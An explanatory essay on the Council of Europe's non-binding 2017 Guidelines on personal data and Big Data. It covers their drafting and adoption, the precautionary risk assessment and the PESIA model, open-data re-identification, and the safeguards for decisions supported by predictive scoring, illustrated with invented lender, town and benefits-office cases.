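# The Council of Europe's 2017 Guidelines on Personal Data in a World of Big Data

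## What are the 2017 Guidelines, and what problem were they written to solve?

The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the protection of individuals* (2017), or 2017 Guidelines, are six pages of non-binding recommendations on the use of personal data in large-scale analysis and prediction. The states that oversee Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, issued them as document T-PD(2017)01, dated 23 January 2017. The recommendations ask governments and organisations to examine, before processing starts, how data analysis may affect people and groups, and to rely less on each person's consent as the main protection. In *Towards a big data regulation based on social and ethical values*, Alessandro Mantelero (2017) called them the first international guidance on Big Data, though he had drafted them and so was not a neutral judge.

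### The treaty and its Committee

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, though all 28 EU states were among its 47 members in 2017. It works largely through treaties, which states choose to join.

Convention 108 is one of these. According to *Framing Big Data in the Council of Europe and the EU* (de Hert and Papakonstantinou, 2020), it was the only binding international data protection instrument for almost fifteen years, until the EU passed its own directive in 1995. States outside Europe can also join. By October 2018, the treaty had 53 Parties, or states legally bound by it. *Opening for signature of the Protocol amending the Convention 108*, published by the Polish data protection authority (UODO), lists them as the 47 Council of Europe members plus Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Mexico, Senegal, Tunisia and Uruguay.

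Article 18 of the treaty set up a Consultative Committee, known as T-PD, in which the Parties sit and vote. Its delegates are mostly officials from ministries and data protection authorities. Germany, for instance, sent people from its interior ministry and its federal data protection commissioner's office to the June 2016 plenary. Between plenaries, a small elected Bureau prepares the Committee's texts.

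While the Committee was working on Big Data, the Council of Europe was also revising the treaty itself. The Council of Europe's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2018) opened for signature on 10 October 2018, and the amended treaty is known as Convention 108+. Under its terms, the Protocol enters into force once all Parties have ratified it or, since 11 October 2023, once 38 have. Portugal was the 29th state to ratify, on 18 October 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Portugal ratification of the Council of Europe Convention No 108*. The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, then lists Hungary, San Marino, Greece and Monaco, and the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records Moldova's ratification on 15 May 2026. That brought the total to 34 as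 of July 2026, four short of the threshold. Norway declared that it would apply the Protocol provisionally from February 2019, according to Overheid.nl.

The introduction to the 2017 Guidelines ties them to the principles of Convention 108 "in the light of" its modernisation. They were therefore written partly with the modernised treaty in mind, which was still not in force nine years later.

### What kind of text it is

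Mantelero describes the 2017 Guidelines as practical instructions without legal force that help the Parties apply Convention 108's general principles to a particular field. Under Section II, the Guidelines recommend measures and do not alter Convention 108 or the European Convention on Human Rights. Some paragraphs, such as 2.10 on keeping records of the assessment, use "shall" where others use "should", but this wording creates no legal duty because the Guidelines are a recommendation.

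De Hert and Papakonstantinou argue that official guidance becomes indirectly binding because organisations know that courts and data protection authorities will take it into account when they enforce the law. Guidance is also quicker to write and update than a statute. The argument is plausible, but it holds for a given text only if courts and authorities use that text.

Section I names rule-makers, controllers and processors as the intended readers. A controller is the person or body that has the power, alone or with others, to make decisions about data processing. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. Most of the recommendations concern controllers; only paragraphs 2.1 and 2.7 and heading 9 are addressed to the Parties. The nine headings are ethical and socially aware use of data, preventive policies and risk assessment, purpose limitation and transparency, the by-design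 approach (safeguards built into a system from the start), consent, anonymisation, the role of human intervention in decisions, open data, and education.

The Guidelines apply to any sector. Mantelero regards this breadth as their main limit, since a hospital or a bank would have liked specific answers about its own uses of analytics. In Section II, the Guidelines acknowledge this limit and leave room for later guidance on health, finance and law enforcement. In an opinion published by the Council of Europe, its media committee later welcomed a draft recommendation on Big Data in culture as this kind of sector-specific guidance.

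### From a group to a person

An invented case shows the problem the Guidelines were written to solve. Suppose a lender holds several years of purchase, address and repayment records, and its software sorts customers into clusters. One cluster contains people who shop late at night and have moved house twice in three years, and its members have missed payments more often than average. The lender predicts that anyone who fits the cluster is a worse risk, and charges them more for credit. A night nurse in the cluster who has never missed a payment therefore pays more because other members missed theirs.

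Mantelero sets out the same sequence in general terms. Analytics first groups people using hidden correlations in large data sets and predicts how each group will behave. Decision-makers base a general strategy on these predictions. They then apply it to individuals because of their group membership, without considering how each person may differ from the model of the group.

Data protection law was developed for a different situation, in which an organisation collects known facts about a known person for a stated reason. Section II of the 2017 Guidelines acknowledges that several traditional principles may be hard to apply to Big Data, and three of them are hard to apply in the lender's case.

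The first is consent, which must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous (paragraph 5.1). When the nurse opened her account, nobody could have told her about the link between night shopping and missed payments, because nobody had found it yet. Withdrawing her own records would do little to change the rule, because the software derived it from thousands of other customers. The lender needs only a few facts about her to place her in the cluster.

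Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation may process data only for specified and legitimate purposes, and not in ways incompatible with them (paragraph 3.1). Much of the value of analytics comes from using data in ways nobody had in mind when it was collected. For example, an address that a customer gave for deliveries might be used to assess credit risk.

Data minimisation requires an organisation to process only the data it needs. Antoinette Rouvroy's *Of Data and Men* (2016), a report for the Committee's Bureau, explained why analytics encourages organisations to keep more. An item's usefulness depends less on what it reveals by itself than on how many other items it can be correlated with. Organisations therefore keep data that have served their purpose and data that might one day prove useful. Even anonymous and trivial records gain value as their number grows. On this account,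 a controller cannot know in advance which data are superfluous and has a commercial reason not to try to identify them.

None of this requires a data breach or a false record, which is why the harm can fall on a whole group. If the nurse's cluster overlaps heavily with an immigrant neighbourhood, the whole neighbourhood pays more for credit, even though every entry in the database is correct and residents have no leak or error to complain about. Mantelero therefore argues that the risks extend beyond the familiar ones of misuse and poor security to other fundamental rights, above all the right to non-discrimination. Paragraph 2.3 covers this "collective dimension" and lists equal treatment among the things to assess. Rouvroy also saw a political loss. People had previously settled the categories of merit and need that govern who gets what in a society through politics or agreement, but now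 those categories would emerge from the data.

The introduction to the 2017 Guidelines lists benefits of Big Data, including higher productivity and better public services. It says that some of the data have nothing to do with people, but that a large part does and directly affects them and their rights. The Committee wanted the processing of this personal data to go ahead under safeguards.

### Why the definition includes the analysis

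Definitions of Big Data usually focus on the volume, velocity and variety of the data. The definition in Section III(a) of the 2017 Guidelines also covers analytics, which is the use of software to extract "new and predictive knowledge" from the data in order to make decisions about individuals and groups.

De Hert and Papakonstantinou define Big Data only as a large collection of data. In their view, it stops at the point where the data are ready for processing, and the processing is a separate procedure that deserves its own examination. They also call the term a made-up catchword and doubt that "big" can have a fixed meaning when the world's stock of data keeps doubling. Their distinction is sound as a description of the technology, but the wider definition makes better sense for a text about protecting people, because the harm to the nurse comes from the prediction. A definition by size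 alone would also have become outdated as quickly as they feared.

A footnote to the definition of personal data similarly includes any information used to single people out from a data set and make decisions about them based on a group profile. Without that footnote, a lender might have argued that a profile of night shoppers describes a type of customer rather than any particular person, and so falls outside data protection.

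### A wider idea of control

European data protection rests on the idea that people should control their own data. Section I of the 2017 Guidelines keeps that idea and states that control requires awareness of how others use the data and real freedom of choice. But Big Data applications are complex and obscure, and individuals mostly lack the knowledge to judge them. The Guidelines therefore recommend that rule-makers replace the purely individual notion of control with a broader one, in which individual control develops into a process of assessing the several kinds of risk that a use of data may bring.

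One alternative would have been an approach from law and economics, described by Rouvroy, that treats personal data as goods and lets people negotiate payment for them. But sellers need to know what their goods are worth, and Rouvroy's point about correlation is that people cannot see the worth of the records that come from them. The approach that Rouvroy finds dominant in Europe focuses on the power gained by holding data and tries to prevent extreme imbalances. The 2017 Guidelines take this second approach.

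The drawback of this shift is that a risk assessment leaves much of the judgment to the controller, who usually stands to gain from the processing, whereas a person who consents decides for herself, however badly informed she may be. The Committee kept consent alongside assessment, and under paragraph 5.1 people must learn the results of the assessment before they agree. How far the other safeguards on the assessment make up for the controller's interest is harder to judge and depends on the details of the procedure.

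The Committee had reason to think nobody else would write such rules soon. The EU had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016. De Hert and Papakonstantinou note that neither the GDPR nor Convention 108+ refers to Big Data. They consider the omission most likely deliberate and conclude that guidance had to fill the gap.

### How the Committee drafted and adopted the text

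The work began with a report by Rouvroy, a researcher at the University of Namur in Belgium. The final version is dated 11 January 2016. Its terms of reference were to find out how data protection could respond to Big Data and to suggest possible revisions of the Convention. The second half goes through the Convention's provisions in turn, from consent and minimisation to decisions made by automated systems. Mantelero, a professor of private law at the Politecnico di Torino, commented on parts of the report and wrote every draft of the 2017 Guidelines.

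The Committee considered his draft at its plenary in Strasbourg from 29 June to 1 July 2016. The agenda, the Council of Europe's *33rd Plenary meeting* (2016), listed the draft for adoption. The secretariat had posted a compilation of comments on 24 June and an addendum on 28 June. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged report* (2016), the delegates instead sent the draft back to the Bureau for revision and planned to adopt it later by written procedure, meaning by correspondence without another meeting.

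When the Bureau met in Paris from 5 to 7 October 2016, the draft was in its third revision. Three representatives of the International Chamber of Commerce, a global business organisation, took part, including Joseph Alhadeff, chair of its digital economy commission, who joined by video link. The Bureau agreed to revise the draft in light of written comments and its discussions, including the exchange with the Chamber. The Council of Europe's *Abridged report* (2016) of 7 October does not include Alhadeff's arguments, so the minutes do not show whether they changed the draft.

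A last round of comments, on a fourth revision, followed in November. In *Fwd*, an email of 11 November, Franklin (2016) forwarded the call for comments to the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition, with a deadline of 25 November. The call had come through the secretariat of the Council of Europe's media committee, which warned that the committee would not have time to form a position and offered to forward individual comments instead. The Bureau then met from 30 November to 2 December, and the Council of Europe's *Agenda* (2016) reserved the first afternoon for the draft.

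The Committee adopted the final text on 23 January 2017 and announced it the next day in the Council of Europe's *Big Data* (2017). In the announcement, the Committee's chair, Alessandra Pierucci, called the text a "first step" that would have to lead to others.

The 2017 Guidelines were not adopted unanimously. According to a footnote on the title page, 50 voting members were consulted, of which Denmark, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg abstained and Germany and Ireland objected. The footnote does not give the number of votes in favour, so it shows only that the other 45 neither abstained nor objected. The five countries knew the draft well. All had delegates at the June plenary, and Luxembourg's delegate, Gérard Lommel, was a vice-chair of the Bureau that revised the text. Neither the footnote nor the minutes of the Bureau's next meeting, in the Council of Europe's *Rapport abrégé* (2017),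 gives their reasons. No public explanation from Germany or Ireland has come to light, so their objections cannot be used to support any particular criticism of the Guidelines.

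## What do the precautionary approach and the risk assessment require, including for open data?

Under heading 2 of the Council of Europe's 2017 Guidelines, the Parties' governments should take a precautionary approach when they regulate data processing, because it is growing more complex and Big Data involves new uses of data (paragraph 2.1). That means acting to prevent serious harm even when nobody can yet calculate how likely it is. Controllers should adopt preventive policies on the risks to individuals and society (2.2), which they identify through an assessment (2.3 to 2.11).

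### The case for precaution and the case against

Mantelero argues that precaution suits any new application of technology whose risks nobody can calculate exactly in advance. He thinks Big Data qualifies because its uses are obscure, its applications are uncertain and its effects on essential parts of society may be large. The lender described earlier, for example, cannot list the clusters until its software has sorted the customers, so it cannot estimate beforehand the chance that one of them will overlap with an immigrant neighbourhood.

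Paragraph 2.1 uses the word "should" and names no particular measure, such as a licence or a ban. One footnote in Mantelero's article misquotes the verb as "shall", but this has no legal effect. Prevention by controllers has a firmer basis. Mantelero connects paragraph 2.2 with a draft article of the modernised treaty that requires controllers to design their processing to prevent or minimise interference with people's rights.

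*Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, argues against the precautionary approach. It claims that rules aimed at speculative concerns hold back the development and adoption of AI, harming economic growth and social progress. It argues that most innovations are beneficial and pose little risk, so governments should encourage them and fix specific problems if they occur.

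ITIF's approach works better for failures that victims can see. Mantelero (2018), in *AI and Big Data*, pointed out that people in groups formed by algorithms do not know the other members and often do not know how their own membership has affected them. The night nurse sees only her own interest rate, so she has no reason to complain, and a regulator that waits for complaints may not learn of the problem for years.

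Mantelero's reason has its own weakness, because it has no obvious limit. Someone can imagine an incalculable harm from almost any new use of data, including a hospital's attempt to predict which patients will need to return. The Guidelines reduce this danger by directing controllers to an assessment that balances people's rights against the other interests involved (2.4). ITIF's objection is therefore strongest against a government that reads paragraph 2.1 alone and treats it as grounds for prohibition.

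The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) raises a later, narrower objection. It argues that precautionary frameworks designed for "big data" AI are a poor fit for generative models such as ChatGPT, and prefers rules for specific applications. This objection does not affect the case of the lender's scoring software. The Council of Europe kept the precautionary approach. ITPro's *Council of Europe urges a "precautionary" approach to algorithmic systems* reported that a committee of ministers had recommended it to all 47 member states, and the 2019 AI Guidelines extended it to developers.

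### How the assessment works

In *Regulating Big Data*, Mantelero (2017) called the risk assessment the core of the Guidelines. The assessment covers the legal, social and ethical impact of the processing (2.3). Paragraph 2.5 divides it into three tasks, which the lender might carry out as follows.

1. It identifies and evaluates the risks to people's rights, and finds that higher prices for one cluster would fall mainly on immigrants.
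2. It develops measures to reduce them, such as removing the number of house moves from the model.
3. It monitors whether it has adopted the measures and whether they work, for example by comparing prices between neighbourhoods six months after launch.

Controllers then review the results regularly (2.9), so the process repeats. If the lender later adds mobile phone records to its model, it should go back to the first task.

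Assessors need the qualifications to judge the legal, social, ethical and technical issues (2.6). Mantelero notes that data protection experts cannot do this alone. The assessors can all be the lender's own employees, since the text does not call for an outside assessor. Where the processing may significantly affect people's rights, the controller should also consult the supervisory authority, the national body that enforces data protection law (2.8).

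The provision on consulting those affected is weaker. Governments should "encourage" the involvement of individuals and groups whom the processing may affect (2.7), but the Guidelines contain no direct instruction to the controller to consult them. Consultation is also difficult in practice, because nobody knows whom to invite until the software has run and created the nurse's cluster.

Controllers document both the assessment and the measures (2.10), and they should make the results public (3.3). If the law protects some of the information as secret, they put it in a separate annex that only the supervisory authority may see. The lender could keep its scoring formula in the annex and still publish the finding about the immigrant neighbourhood. A controller might be tempted to put embarrassing findings in the annex too, and only the supervisory authority could catch this, by reading the annex.

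Authorities should take the controller's measures into account when they consider administrative sanctions (2.11). The provision does not specify how much the measures should count or in which direction, though the natural reading is that good measures reduce a fine. This gives controllers a reason to act on the assessment, but only in countries whose authorities can and do impose fines.

### Design measures and trial runs

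Controllers choose their by-design measures based on the risk assessment (4.1). They should design the processing to minimise redundant or marginal data and avoid hidden bias, both when collecting and when analysing data (4.2).

Mantelero gives an example of each kind of bias. Boston used a smartphone app to detect potholes, but fewer poor and elderly residents owned smartphones, so the data underrepresented their streets. The city noticed this gap and corrected for it. The insurer Progressive put monitoring devices in cars and counted late-night driving against the driver. Its data may have been accurate, but the rule did not distinguish people driving home from a party from low-paid workers on night shifts, who paid more as a result.

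Where technically feasible, controllers should test their design on a limited amount of data before using it on a larger scale (4.3). Our lender could run its model on 5,000 old accounts, leaving out one field at a time. If the model predicts missed payments almost as well without house moves, and the price gap between neighbourhoods shrinks, the lender has evidence for dropping that field. Testing this way partly solves the problem that a controller cannot know in advance which data are superfluous. The lender would also see the clusters before launch, while there is still time to consult the people in them.

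A minority that makes up 1% of customers would supply only about 50 of the trial's 5,000 accounts, too few to show a modest difference in treatment.

Under paragraph 4.4, controllers should avoid, as far as possible, inferring sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, from ordinary data. If they do infer it, they should protect the ordinary data as strictly as sensitive data. For example, a shopping history used to infer a pregnancy would need the same safeguards as a medical record.

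### Where the ethical values come from

Mantelero calls the whole procedure the Privacy, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (PESIA), a term that does not appear in the Guidelines. An ethical assessment needs values to measure against, and he describes PESIA's values as three layers, each more specific than the last.

The most general layer is international human rights charters, such as the European Convention on Human Rights (1.2). Below it are the ethical values "commonly accepted in the relevant community or communities" (1.2). The most specific layer is the work of an ethics committee, which decides what these values mean for one particular use of data (1.3). For the lender, the charters supply the rule against discrimination. Community values might include the view that people who work nights in the local hospital should not get worse credit terms because of it. A committee would have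 to decide whether the lender may use shopping hours at all.

The committee is optional. If the assessment shows a high impact on ethical values, controllers "could" set one up or use an existing one. It should be independent, with impartial members selected for their competence and experience, but the text does not specify who selects them. A lender that appoints and pays its own committee would have some influence over it, even if the members were well qualified.

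### Comparison with the GDPR's assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Under the 2017 Guidelines, which set no such threshold, controllers should evaluate the risks of each processing activity that involves Big Data (2.5). Only the further steps of consulting the authority and setting up an ethics committee depend on a high or significant impact.

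The Guidelines and the GDPR differ less in scope than Mantelero suggested in 2017, when he wrote that assessment under the GDPR focuses mainly on data security and data quality. In his more careful 2018 article, he acknowledges that the GDPR refers to rights and freedoms in general, and that its recital 75 mentions discrimination and other significant "economic or social disadvantage". He objects that Article 35 and the first templates from national authorities do not give ethical and social issues enough prominence. An EU lender should therefore look for discrimination under either text. The Guidelines add the community's values and the effects on society as a whole to the assessment.

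The two also differ in legal force. Mantelero first proposed a compulsory assessment that included social and ethical effects, but businesses found it too burdensome and complex. By 2018 he recommended a voluntary one because it would be more acceptable to controllers. He recalls that the Committee's discussions, which included outside stakeholders, had shown that it would be difficult to make the ethical and social part compulsory, but he does not name the stakeholders who raised this.

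His retreat is understandable, but the controllers most likely to volunteer are those already inclined to be careful. A lender that profits from the nurse's cluster can complete the GDPR assessment and stop there. A lender that also wants to do the Guidelines' assessment can combine the two, since de Hert and Papakonstantinou find the Guidelines compatible with the GDPR.

### A town publishes its records

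Open data is public information that anyone may use, change and share for any purpose under an open licence. Public and private bodies should consider carefully what they release, because others might use it to draw inferences about individuals and groups (8.1). Their assessment should cover the effects of merging different open data sets (8.2). Data protection principles apply as long as someone could use the data to identify or re-identify a person (6.1).

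An invented town of 20,000 people shows why merging matters. The town publishes one row per resident, with a case number instead of a name. Each row gives the person's district (10 possibilities), year of birth (80), sex (2) and whether they receive housing benefit. The first three fields make 10 × 80 × 2 = 1,600 combinations, so 12.5 residents share each one on average. A neighbour who knows these three facts about a woman cannot tell which of about a dozen rows is hers.

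Later the town releases a transport survey of the same residents, with the same three fields and case numbers, plus household size (4 classes) and car ownership (3 classes). Anyone can now use the case numbers to join the two datasets row by row. The joined data has 1,600 × 4 × 3 = 19,200 possible combinations, or about one resident per combination. The neighbour, who can see how many people live next door and whether they have a car, finds the row for the woman who lives there and learns that she receives housing benefit.

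These averages assume that residents are spread evenly across the combinations. If each person is equally likely to have any combination, chance will leave some combinations empty and put several people in others. About 35% of residents, some 7,000 people, would then be the only ones with their combination, compared with practically nobody before the survey. Real towns are less even. An 85-year-old in a large household with several cars stands out, while a couple in their forties with one car may share their combination with many others. The data also contain no names, so linking a row to a name still requires a named source, such as an electoral roll or the neighbour's knowledge.

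Replacing names with case numbers is pseudonymisation, which keeps a link between records. It can reduce the risk but does not exempt the controller from data protection rules (4.5). Under paragraph 6.2, the town should weigh the time, effort and resources needed for re-identification and be able to demonstrate that its safeguards are adequate. The town could hardly demonstrate that here, since both files are free and joining them takes minutes.

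Removing the case numbers would help a good deal, because the neighbour could then match the two sets only on the three shared fields, which would again leave her with about a dozen rows. She would still learn the answer if everyone in those rows received housing benefit. The town could also publish the decade of birth instead of the year, which would cut the 19,200 combinations to 1,920, with about ten residents in each. Researchers would then have less detailed data.

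Two other safeguards work poorly for open data. Controllers may back up technical measures with contracts that forbid re-identification (6.3), but such a ban is hard to reconcile with a licence that allows use for any purpose. They should also review the risk regularly as technology develops (6.4), but the town cannot recall copies already downloaded. If another agency had published the survey two years later, the town's assessment could have been sound when it was made but wrong afterwards. This is one of the clearer cases for precaution, and a good reason to publish coarser data from the start.

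The other risk in paragraph 8.1 would remain even if the data were perfectly anonymous. If the records show that most people in one district receive housing benefit, a lender can raise its prices for the whole district without identifying anyone.

### Objections to the model

Community values are the vaguest part of the assessment. A national lender has customers in hundreds of communities, and the majority in one of them may see nothing wrong with charging a minority more. The charters should rule out the worst results, but they are very general. The Guidelines acknowledge that context makes it difficult to prescribe ethical rules (1.2). According to an article published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, no uniform set of values is possible, so the assessment has to be modular and adaptable. This explains the vagueness but gives the lender no guidance on what to do.

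Mantelero's research group in Turin tried a more practical approach as part of VIRT-EU, an EU-funded project on ethics in connected devices. According to *Final Report* (Shklovski, Ustek-Spilda and colleagues, 2019), the group studied decisions by data protection authorities and European courts to find the values behind them, and used those values as the benchmark for its PESIA questionnaire. A controller can look up past decisions, though they are less help with a use of data that no court has considered.

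Ethics committees were meant to fill the gap, so their optional status is a weakness. Mantelero's 2018 model, a successor to PESIA centred on human rights, has two main elements, a questionnaire and an expert committee. *The Social and Ethical Component in AI Systems Design and Management*, a chapter of his later book *Beyond Data*, adds that the public should take part in the assessment alongside experts.

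Mantelero, who drafted the Guidelines, also changed his mind about their use of a general assessment that is not tied to any sector. By 2018 he thought that a separate impact assessment for Big Data was unnecessary and that assessments should be specific to the field of use. In a smart city, for instance, civic participation and equal treatment matter most, whereas in healthcare freedom of choice and the duty to do no harm may matter more.

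De Hert and Papakonstantinou criticize the Guidelines for treating Big Data as a matter of individual rights when its bigger risks fall on groups. In their reading, the Committee knew about the group risks and set out only to make the existing system of individual rights work better for Big Data.

Mantelero gives a partial reply in his 2018 article. Several rights in the charters protect groups directly or indirectly, and an assessment can examine effects on a group before any individual has a claim. But he concedes that legal thinking about human rights still focuses mainly on individuals. Discrimination law uses familiar categories such as sex and religion, while algorithms sort people by habits and lifestyle into groups whose membership keeps changing. He doubts that binding remedies for such groups will come soon and offers voluntary assessment as an alternative.

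The reply works for finding group harm, but much less well for stopping it. A careful lender would discover the problem with the nurse's cluster, but if it went ahead anyway, the Guidelines would give the people in that cluster no way to object as a group.

### Has anyone carried out a PESIA?

The best evidence comes from VIRT-EU, which ran from 2017 to 2019. In February 2019, the project presented a full PESIA model covering individual and collective risks (VIRT-EU, 2019). One part of the questionnaire dealt with privacy and followed existing impact assessments. The other used short cases to introduce questions about ethical and social effects. Shklovski and colleagues explain that it had no risk threshold because there are no settled ways to measure ethical and social risks.

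The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, tried the questions on privacy researchers, advisers and members of the public, who found the language too technical. Participants at a workshop in London, including policy specialists, academics and professional privacy officers, judged the questionnaire too abstract and general, and thought that most potential users would not understand it. The project simplified it and added a risk management method suggested by a participant from the airline industry. Participants at a second workshop, in Amsterdam, responded very positively. In July, VIRT-EU (2019) issued a version revised for developers of connected devices.

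These were trials of a questionnaire, and the London result supports the criticism of vagueness, since even specialists struggled. IMPETUS, a project that checked its own tools against European data protection law and ethical guidelines, suggested the questionnaire could be useful and could be adapted to other technologies, but did not report completing one. No PESIA completed by a controller has been found.

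## What protects a person when predictions are used to decide about them?

A risk assessment can make harmful decisions rarer, but some people will still be harmed. Suppose a city's housing benefit office buys software that gives each claimant a fraud-risk score from 0 to 100. The software learned from ten years of past claims and also uses household electricity readings from the city's utility company. One claimant, a warehouse worker, scores 87. A caseworker must decide whether to suspend his payments while investigators look into his claim.

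The 2017 Guidelines protect a person in two ways. Several paragraphs limit the data that can go into a prediction, and paragraphs 7.1 to 7.6 deal with how the decision-maker uses the prediction.

### Limits on the data behind the score

The utility collected the electricity readings for billing. Under paragraph 3.1 of the Council of Europe's Guidelines, nobody should process data further in a way that the person concerned "might consider unexpected, inappropriate or otherwise objectionable". A use could count as unexpected if it exposes people to different or greater risks than the original purpose did. Billing exposed the warehouse worker to the risk of a wrong bill, but the office's use of the readings could lose him the money for his rent, so the office would struggle to defend it.

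This test is based on how the person would see the reuse, so it protects them more than asking whether two purposes are related. But taken literally, it would forbid too much, since anyone committing fraud would object to a fraud check. It makes more sense to ask what a reasonable claimant would expect.

Rouvroy proposed a firmer rule that would extend purpose limitation to anonymised data where appropriate, because a model built from other people's anonymous records can still be used to classify someone. The Guidelines' data protection principles don't apply to properly anonymised data (6.1), so the office could train its software on anonymised old claims, whatever their original purpose. The principles would apply again only when the software scored the warehouse worker. Rouvroy also rejected innovation as a reason to relax the rule. She pointed out that Convention 108 makes allowances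 for scientific research, but neither it nor the European Convention on Human Rights protects a "freedom to innovate".

The office would have difficulty relying on consent. Under the Guidelines, consent is not freely given if a clear imbalance of power affects the person's decision, and the controller should demonstrate that there is no such imbalance or that it did not affect the decision (5.3). A man who needs housing benefit can hardly refuse the office's terms, so the office would need another legal basis, such as a statute on benefit fraud.

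Where people have a real choice, the controller might offer an interface that simulates the effects of the processing, in addition to telling them the assessment's results (5.1). For example, a lender could show applicants how sharing their shopping records would change their interest rate. Controllers must also give people easy technical ways to react to incompatible uses of their data and withdraw consent (5.2).

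Rouvroy doubted that better information would be enough. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, she gave three reasons why people leave default settings alone: changing them takes effort for an uncertain reward, people assume that whoever chose the default knew best, and they fear losing an advantage they already have. She recommended opt-in systems and wanted controllers to stop offering benefits in exchange for consent. The Guidelines contain neither measure, so a supermarket could still offer a discount for agreeing to profiling, as long as it had no clear power over the customer.

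The last of these limits concerns sensitive data. According to a footnote to the Guidelines' definition, this category matters particularly when ordinary data, reused or combined, reveal a person's health, ethnic origin, beliefs or similar traits. Rouvroy gives several examples, such as film choices that hint at political opinions. She also repeats a claim by the consultancy Deloitte that supermarket purchases can indicate a person's health about as accurately as a medical examination, but Deloitte sells analytics and she gives no test results. Her worry would apply even if the predictions were less accurate, because an insurer that could detect even a modest tendency to a disease would know something about its customers that they might not know themselves.

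She therefore questioned whether a fixed list of sensitive categories could still prevent discrimination. Paragraph 4.4 keeps the list, but its safeguards also cover ordinary data used to infer information in those categories. The safeguards work less well when the software never labels anyone as ill. For example, it might raise the score of people with gaps in their income, and some of those gaps might come from hospital stays. Illness would then affect the decision even though nobody had set out to infer it.

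### From the score to the decision

Paragraph 7.1 sets the general rule that the use of Big Data should preserve the autonomy of human intervention in decisions. The caseworker needs the authority to decide and enough time to read the file. She would have little autonomy if the software stopped payments automatically at a score of 80 and she could only restart them later. Rouvroy describes an extreme case, an airport system that detects suspicious behaviour and immediately shuts the doors and stops the lifts. Staff have to act on the alert even if they disagree with it.

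Under paragraph 7.2, the decision should take into account all the circumstances concerning the data. Suppose the man's score is high because he has had three addresses in two years and his income varies from week to week. The software had these facts right but did not have the reasons for them. His file shows that a fire destroyed his first flat, that the city put him in temporary housing, and that his agency pays him by the shift.

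The caseworker should also know how often high scores are wrong. Suppose 100 of the city's 10,000 claimants are committing fraud, and the software flags 500 people, including 60 of those 100. That is far better than picking claimants at random, but the other 440 people flagged, or 88%, are honest. A caseworker who doesn't know this may read a score of 87 as an 87% chance of fraud.

If a decision might significantly affect the man's rights or have legal effects, he can ask to be told the reasoning behind the processing and what it means for him (7.3). The caseworker might tell him that his changes of address and irregular income raised the score, and that she has suspended payments until he sends his payslips. She can explain only what the software's supplier has made available to her. He also has to know the score exists before he can ask about it. Under paragraph 3.2, the office should inform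 people about the possible impact of different uses of their data, but nothing under heading 7 requires it to mention the score in its decision letter.

Paragraph 7.4 allows the caseworker, "on the basis of reasonable arguments", not to rely on the recommendation. The fire and the payslips should be enough to meet that standard. A manager who disciplined her for departing from the score would be acting against the Guidelines.

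Suppose 2,000 of the claimants were born abroad and 8,000 were not, 1% of each group commits fraud, and the 440 honest people the software flagged include 220 from each group. The software then wrongly flagged 11.1% of honest claimants born abroad (220 of 1,980) and 2.8% of the other honest claimants (220 of 7,920). An honest claimant born abroad was four times as likely to come under suspicion. If such figures are enough to presume direct or indirect discrimination, under paragraph 7.5 the office and its supplier should demonstrate that there was none.

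The figures are hard to get. The warehouse worker knows his own result and perhaps a neighbour's, while the office holds the other 9,998. A journalist, a campaign group or a supervisory authority is more likely than he is to discover the pattern. Publishing the risk assessment would help if the office had compared error rates.

Finally, people affected by a decision based on Big Data have the right to challenge it before a competent authority (7.6). The Guidelines do not specify which authority, and a recommendation cannot create a right of appeal where national law provides none. Heading 7 also does not suspend the decision during the challenge, so the man could lose his flat in the fourth month even if he wins in the eighth.

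### Decisions that software supports and decisions it makes

All six paragraphs can apply to decisions a person makes with the help of analytics. The heading refers to "Big Data-supported decisions", and paragraphs 7.3 and 7.4 assume a human decision-maker.

Article 22 of the GDPR is narrower. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

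Article 22 of the GDPR would apply if the benefits software suspended payments by itself, but not if a caseworker considered the file before deciding. The rest of the GDPR would apply in both cases. This gives an organisation a reason to put a person at the end of the process, even one who approves everything. Adding a person does not avoid the Guidelines' safeguards, which apply however carefully the caseworker reviews the file. But the Guidelines are not binding, whereas a breach of Article 22 can lead to a fine.

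### Rouvroy's argument and the adopted text

Both approaches rely on staff being willing to disagree with the software. Rouvroy argued in 2016 that they would seldom do so, even when the system only made recommendations. Overruling it takes time, which lowers measured productivity, and exposes staff to blame. A caseworker who ignores the score and pays a fraudster has to answer for the loss herself, but if she follows it and suspends an honest claimant's payments, she can point to the software.

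According to Rouvroy, the decision-maker would also have to defend her choice with arguments at least as quantifiable as the prediction, so clemency and a sense of fairness would not count. Staff who never use their own judgment would eventually lose it and be unable to decide anything if the system broke down.

Paragraph 7.4 solves only part of this problem. It protects the freedom to disagree, and its standard of "reasonable arguments" is easier to meet than a demand for numerical ones. But under this paragraph only a caseworker who departs from the score needs arguments, so the imbalance that Rouvroy described remains. Paragraph 7.2 partly corrects this, because a decision that follows the score should also consider the context.

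Her second argument concerns the draft of the modernised treaty, which gave people a right to know the reasoning behind data processing when its results were applied to them. Rouvroy called this "unrealistic" for self-learning systems. They find patterns without starting from a theory or hypothesis, and she thought nobody could explain that process in a way people would understand. Even a successful explanation would leave out where the data came from and how they were cleaned.

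Rouvroy proposed replacing this right with a right to be told the reasons for the decision in view of the person's specific circumstances. The caseworker would then have to explain why she suspended this man's payments, given his fire and his payslips, and could not just cite the software's score of 87. Rouvroy expected this to make decisions open to challenge and force decision-makers to accept responsibility for them.

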